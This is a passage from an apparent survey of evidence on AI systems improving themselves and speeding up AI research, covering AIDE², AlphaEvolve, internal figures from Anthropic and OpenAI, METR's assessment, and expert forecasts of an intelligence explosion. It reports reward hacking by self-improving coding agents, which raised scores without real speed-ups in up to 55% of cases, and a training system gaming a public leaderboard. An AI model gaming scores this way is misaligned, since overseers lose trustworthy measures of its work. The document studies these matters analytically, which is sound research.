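
In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the program accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the program accepted two and four rewrites.

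Seven accepted rewrites are less impressive than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what would happen if every proposal were exactly as good as the first agent but each score included some luck. The first proposal would have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the second 1/3, and so on. After 99 proposals, the loop would have accepted

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

of them on average. It would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. For AIDE² the figure would be somewhat lower, because some of its proposals crashed and received no score.

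Tests on four outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because they had no influence on which rewrites were kept. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, including one that involved the code of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the main run. Progress was uneven, though, as an agent from the middle of the run, the 47th proposal, did better than the final agent on two of the four.

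### What AIDE² changed

The first inner agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution with a different strategy, which helps when one line of work stops improving.

The first agent also included its whole history in every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

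Some of the new code did nothing useful. One rule was meant to keep the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's decisions, they found that the rule had never changed any of them. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but part of the rise in the private score may have come from it rather than from better research. The repair can't explain the results on the outside benchmarks.

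Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which here means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers then used these programs in training real neural networks to see whether the speed-up survived. The first agent hacked the score in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%), and the production agent in 15 (39%). The final agent therefore did better than the production agent by only three cases.

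Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July announcement, gives higher rates for all three agents (63%, 34% and 42%) but shows the same pattern. The fall in hacking is encouraging because nobody had selected agents for it. The final agent's prompts tell the model to prefer solutions that hold up on unseen data, but the researchers did not test which change reduced the hacking. Such measures don't always help. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that a brief self-critique cut hacking on similar tasks by 17 to 19 points in some settings but increased it in others.

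### Was it the first evidence?

Weco bases its claim on its own scale. At Level 1, a system improves repeatedly under a fixed budget, the gains carry over to new tasks, and the result compares well with human engineering. At Level 2, which Weco calls "ignition", the improved agent is also a better improver. At Level 3, according to iCompaas, gains grow while effort stays fixed. Weco claims only Level 1 for its system and said it did not think the system was near an intelligence explosion.

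AIDE² is good evidence for Level 1, and its outside benchmarks and strong human baseline make it more convincing than most earlier work. But calling it the first depends on Weco's definition. STOP had already improved its own improver, and *Bilevel Autoresearch (2026)*, which appeared before Weco's announcement, describes an outer research loop that rewrites how an inner loop searches. Level 1 also doesn't require recursion in the sense used in this survey, because the same unchanged production agent ran the outer loop throughout the main run.

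To test for Level 2, Srikanth and colleagues took the agent from the middle of the run and had it run the outer loop. They compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final score was 0.780 for the mid-run agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The mid-run agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster.

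The result is inconclusive, as Srikanth and colleagues say, because three runs of each agent are too few to show that the two are about equal. If they are, a few days of automated search produced an improver as good as one that took engineers two years. The test also left out the first inner agent, so it doesn't show whether the 47th proposal, which descended from that agent, was a better improver.

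### Faster training and automatic training

A system can also speed up the development of its successors without editing itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. It keeps a varied collection of good programs and builds on them. Chen, Wang and Qu cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Google reported these gains:

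- a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average
- a 23% speed-up in an important piece of code for training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%
- a speed-up of up to 32.5% in another piece of code that many language models use

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so if it makes training cheaper, Google can train a better Gemini, which can make AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings. But each round of this loop has a small effect. The 23% speed-up cut the code's running time by about 19% but total training time by only 1%, so the code must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even infinitely fast code would have saved only that 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said that each round takes months.

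In 2026, A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of post-training without human intervention. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on general text into a useful one. It scored 0.86 on an NVIDIA reasoning challenge, where the top human entry scored 0.87. The model had 14 billion weights according to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), but 30 billion according to other accounts.

The system came close to the best human entry, which shows that software can do much of the routine work of post-training. The score should be treated with some caution because the system used the challenge's public leaderboard to guide its choices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that its internal measure reached record highs without any improvement on the outside target. The system's developers don't interpret the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement, and a good score for the trained model doesn't show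 that the trainer got better at training.

### A better product or a better improver?

Liu and colleagues make the same point about self-improving agents in general, that a loop can keep producing better agents while its own method stays the same. In their October 2026 audit, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They checked how often researchers look for the difference between better agents and a better method.

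| What a study would need to show | A suitable test | Studies that report the test |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in choosing it | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Separate tests at several stages | 27 of the 45 that claim this |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full runs, each tested separately | 20 of 90 |
| The loop beats other uses of the same resources | A comparison with an equal budget | 33 of 90 |
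| The improver is better | Old and new improvers start from the same system with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim this |

The true figures for the first row may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and it too often classified studies as having good tests. People checked a random sample of 22 of these studies and found that 45% had used fresh tasks, compared with 60% in the table.

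An agent's gains can be much smaller on tasks it did not use to improve itself. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-editing coding agent, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks it used to improve itself, but the same scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Gains can also turn out smaller on retesting. In a study called Athanor, 19 of 23 winning candidates scored higher on their first test than their average on later tests, as one would expect if luck had helped them win.

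Researchers reported a comparison in 23 of the 26 studies in which they claimed a better improver, and the proposed method did better in 22. But many of these comparisons resemble the one for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a changing improver and a fixed one end up working on different systems.

The swap test avoids this problem. Suppose a coding agent has raised its own score on a benchmark from 20% to 50%, and researchers want to know whether it has also become better at making such improvements.

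1. They make two identical copies of a third agent, which solves 30% of the tasks.
2. The original agent improves one copy, and the improved agent improves the other. Both have the same model, time and money.
3. The researchers test the two results on tasks that neither improver has seen.
4. They repeat the whole comparison enough times to rule out luck.

If both copies reach about 40%, the loop has made the agent better at coding but not at making improvements. If the original agent's copy reaches 40% and the improved agent's copy reaches 48%, the agent has also become better at making improvements.

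Comparing the old and new agents on an equal budget for the next round leaves out the cost of creating the new one. Pu and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, with total costs reported separately. A new improver that gains eight more points per round may not be worthwhile if the money spent creating it would have paid for ten more rounds with the old one.

Four studies in the audit both ran this test and claimed a better improver. STOP had mixed results that depended on the model. The later improver did better in the other three, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. The opening section gave MetaRSI's results. Sivia compared its original and learned methods for updating the same skill. MASS is less convincing because its gains were in AI judges' scores, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

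These results support the claim that software can improve an improver, at least in some settings. Repeating the swap test over several generations could show whether each new improver's advantage is larger than the previous one's, but it would be expensive. Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough runs to settle even one such comparison for AIDE².

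## What records from inside AI companies show

The experiments described so far tested single loops on modest budgets. AI companies run a much larger loop, in which researchers use the current model to help build the next one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much this helps. The figures cover real work on leading models, but they have no comparison group, because nobody built the same models without AI. They also measure different things, from the speed of a single task to the progress of a whole company.

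### From a faster task to a better model

If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a job that used to take 100 hours takes 80/10 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole job is about 3.6 times as fast. The unassisted work's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up could never exceed five, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

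Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a note on Anthropic's data, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (factor increase in computing power)^0.45. By this formula, if researchers worked 3.6 times as fast with the same computers, research would go about twice as fast.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement would make models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

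| What gets faster | Speed-up | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of a researcher's tasks | 10 | |
| The researcher's whole job | 3.6 | Tasks that AI doesn't help with |
| Research on algorithms | 2.0 | A fixed supply of computers for experiments |
| Improvement of the models | 1.5 | Training compute, which grows no faster than before |

The inputs other than Greenblatt's exponents are invented, but they show how figures of 10 and 1.5 could both be accurate for the same company. Anthropic reported a similar gap in 2026. In March, its research staff typically estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. But in April, as Kwa notes, the company said the effect on its overall progress was "well short" of a doubling.

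### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share may be higher, because the rest includes code that ordinary programs generated automatically. But the share doesn't measure how fast a company does research, which might not speed up even if a model wrote all the code.

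The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's essay elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but output per engineer was flat until 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Engineers must be writing code that they would previously have left unwritten, because they couldn't have produced this much just by doing their old mix of work faster. If they had spent half their time coding, and every project still needed the same ratio of code to other work, even instant coding would only have doubled their output. Some of the extra code is valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the work would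 have taken a person four years. Other additions matter less, such as Kwa's example of a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

To estimate how much the extra code increased research productivity, Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a standard economic model, eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than the model assumes.

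Kwa's figure changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this and assuming AI helps less with the most important code lowers Kwa's figure to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which others at METR dispute. It is a reasonable reading of the code data, but it depends heavily on the assumption that researchers choose their tasks well. If they write extra code because it has become easy or fun, some of that code is counted as progress.

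### Asking the staff

The estimate of quadrupled output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because some respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

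METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a February 2026 report to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including the survey.

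The best reason for caution is another METR result from 2025, which Kwa recounts. Experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The result shows that people can badly misjudge AI's effect even on work they have just finished. Anthropic's staff may still be right that AI speeds them up, since the developers in the study were partly new to the tools and the models were much weaker.

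### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

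This is strong evidence that Claude got much better at a well-defined task with a reliable evaluator. As Anthropic warns, it doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers have already optimised the code for their largest models.

A more open-ended project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

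The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so the result is more impressive than the code test. But if the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and much of the difficulty in research is finding a question whose answer can be scored.

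### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail on how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that the median rose steeply from about $150 in late July, and guesses that this was when staff got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

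OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This comes closer to measuring research, but OpenAI's computing power grew considerably over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents now solve many of those problems.

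Over six months, people still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Computing power may be another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power used for those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. They evidently had other experiments waiting for computing power, as one would expect if it was scarcer than ideas.

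### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models.

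The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described in the section on growth models. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
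| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from other assumptions, such as how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgement, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

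METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean some of the later rise is an illusion. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including those models distorts the comparison. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone, but that the results from unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. So there is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving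 faster on benchmarks, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent agents' code changes that pass a well-known coding benchmark's tests. This affects the estimate only if the gap between tests and real work has changed, which is possible as companies run out of hard enough benchmarks.

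### How much of it is due to AI?

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

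In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate to the original pace of 1 gives the same figure.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because it rests on redacted evidence. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check and argued that the details could help other companies go faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. The 80% deserves some weight as the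 informed opinion of people who saw much more than the public, but outsiders can't tell how much a different reading of the data should change it.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

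### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Because training compute has not grown any faster, Cotra reasons that algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old one. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup.

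If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of computers for experiments grows as before, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. To make progress two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Kwa's figure is much lower, at about 3.5 times. Most of the difference arises because Kwa asks what would double the pace of research, while Cotra asks what would double the rate at which models improve, which also depends on training compute. Compute's share may be small, if Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress. If algorithms supplied 90% of it, algorithmic progress would need to be only 2.1 times as fast to double the total, and squaring that gives about 4.5. Rising difficulty would still push the figure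 up.

Cotra notes that an estimate of 10 fits informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The polls add little support, because staff voted with emoji and METR itself treated the result as very loose evidence.

### One speed-up or a series of them

A company can get faster once without entering a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose a laboratory's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index, and a new tool permanently doubles the pace. They will gain 20 points in each of the next three years. If each year's model instead doubles the pace again, the gains will be 20, 40 and 80 points. The first year looks the same in both cases. METR measured about one year of faster progress, so its main estimate fits either pattern.

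The loop is recursive, in the sense used since the opening section, only if better models make the company better at producing the next ones. The code data suggest that newer models help more than older ones did. According to Kwa, output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, as the company gave its staff more capable models. METR's judgement about AI's share supports the other requirement, that this help leads to better models.

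Cotra's point about difficulty strengthens the case somewhat. As in the growth models, a fixed amount of help from AI loses its effect as ideas get harder to find, so even a steady doubling needs help that keeps growing. But this argument comes from a model, and a fixed boost could last a year. Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself is a separate question that depends on the thresholds in those models.

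A company could test the first link more directly with something like the swap test from the previous section. It would randomly assign teams the newest model or the previous one, give them equal computing power, and compare what they discovered over several months. METR has found it hard to run trials in which developers must work without AI, because so many refuse. Comparing two generations of model would avoid that problem, though it would slow the company's progress somewhat and researchers might still object to using the older model.

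### What people still do

People choose the goals at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what their agents write. Anthropic says its staff similarly decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. They also review code, but have fallen behind as Claude writes more of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

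Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is acquiring this kind of judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave several models the work up to that point and had each suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

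These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people, but choosing the next step in an investigation is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

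Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That may be right about the past, but choosing well matters more as experiments become easier to run. The company's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and a bad choice still uses up computing power. If setting directions is 5% of the work and people do it no faster than today, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its current speed, however quickly AI does the rest.

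## What researchers expect, and how good such forecasts are

A year of faster progress at one company can't show whether the speed-up will continue, which is why many people have asked researchers what they expect. Some expect an intelligence explosion within a year or two, and a few don't think AI can improve itself recursively. Their answers are hard to compare because the researchers were asked about different events.

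### Good's argument as a survey question

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked people who had published in six leading AI venues how likely a version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). According to the argument, once AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

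The 299 people who rated the argument gave a median answer of "about even", meaning a 41% to 60% chance that it is correct. The median was the same in 2016 and 2022. Respondents disagreed widely, at least in the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% chose "about even", and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. As of January 2026, the survey's organiser, AI Impacts, listed no later round on its blog.

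Respondents could agree that progress "could" become ten times as fast without expecting it to, and they weren't asked when AI will do nearly all research. Grace and colleagues also asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years later and an 80% chance 30 years later. The median respondent thus expected progress to accelerate, but probably not suddenly. In an earlier poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents similarly expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

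Dates from such surveys depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. On the task question, people who named a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the views of the rest could differ.

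### A serious risk, but how likely?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

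Some of the 20 may take the risk of an explosion seriously without thinking it probable. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but the participants disagreed about when it might happen.

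The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who write about a subject are more likely to think it matters, although the interviewers did look for dissenters. They also used Claude to classify participants' positions on some questions, and did not measure whether another coder would have agreed.

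Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One explanation is that company researchers have watched the models improve firsthand. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

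The divide is not absolute. Two of the best-known academics in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, joined Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in writing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They evidently think the possibility deserves attention, but they may still disagree about how likely it is.

### Why experts interpret the same evidence differently

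In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible, but none on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

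- AI does a growing share of the research, and each gain helps it do more. Productivity rises from perhaps 20% above the level of people working alone to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that level.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small for the gains to compound, and its abilities level off early.
- AI never learns to do certain tasks, so progress can go only as fast as people do them.
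- Research keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain essential.

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away evidence against it. When they wrote, leading models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. If models then learned to do the task, the person who expected slow progress could say that it had been unusually easy to define and check.

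That is a fair description of the debate, but the four pictures make different predictions. If people keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, the fourth looks more plausible than the third. Toner and colleagues include such changes in their list of things to track. Timing is a harder problem, because evidence that AI can set research priorities may not appear until shortly before it can do everything else.

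Participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research were fully automated. Some thought an AI that could do this research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. In that case, an intelligence explosion inside AI companies might take some time to affect the rest of the world.

### The chance of a threefold speed-up

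In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting general events, to estimate the probability of a more precisely defined event. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. A model that uses twice the computing power of an earlier one, with algorithms that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

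Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

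METR concluded that this result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But the experts' median hardly moved, which is odd because AI that could do such projects would have overcome a major obstacle to automated research. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed, or doubted that success would be enough. With so few people, the small shift could also be an accident of who took part. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR calls the results suggestive.

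### Named forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Several well-known people and one company have made forecasts or set targets of their own. In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark gave a probability for AI that can build its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that he had changed his mind (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI's target comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026).

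| Who and when | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model is able to train its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | Target of March 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
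| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year if nothing slows AI down |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are compatible. A model could train its successor without help and still take as long as people would, or produce only a small improvement. That would meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement without causing an explosion.

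Clark also describes the event in two ways, as a model that "could plausibly" build its successor and as one that is able to train it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast as the chance of a model "fully training its successor". This is a stricter condition, because a company could have a model able to train its successor and choose not to use it for that.

### The reasons behind them

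Clark co-founded a company with an interest in the answer, but he relied mainly on public evidence, so readers can check his reasoning. In one of the tests he cites, AI agents try to improve small language models through further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, while versions of the same models trained by professional teams scored 51%. Clark put the chance for 2027 at only 30% because AI had not yet shown much of the creativity that he thinks research sometimes needs.

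He added that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a "fundamental deficiency" in current technology. That claim goes too far, because his own forecast leaves up to a 40% chance that the event won't happen by then, and a shortage of computers or a decision to slow down could also delay it.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel's estimate changed mainly because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need this. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true, companies mostly want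 a training method that works, and AI could find one by persistently combining known ideas.

The reply is good, but a training method is harder to check than a proof, because what works in small experiments may not work in large models.

In the debate, Erdil gave a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thought companies would probably fully automate AI research in 2027 and that progress would then accelerate a lot. They agreed that even Erdil's figure is high enough to require serious preparation.

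OpenAI's 2028 date is a target that the company can help bring about. OpenAI also set an earlier target, an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026, and Altman called the two targets the "core thrust" of its research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met the earlier target. It described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the 2028 target, because the company set the earlier target, described what would count as meeting it and judged the result itself.

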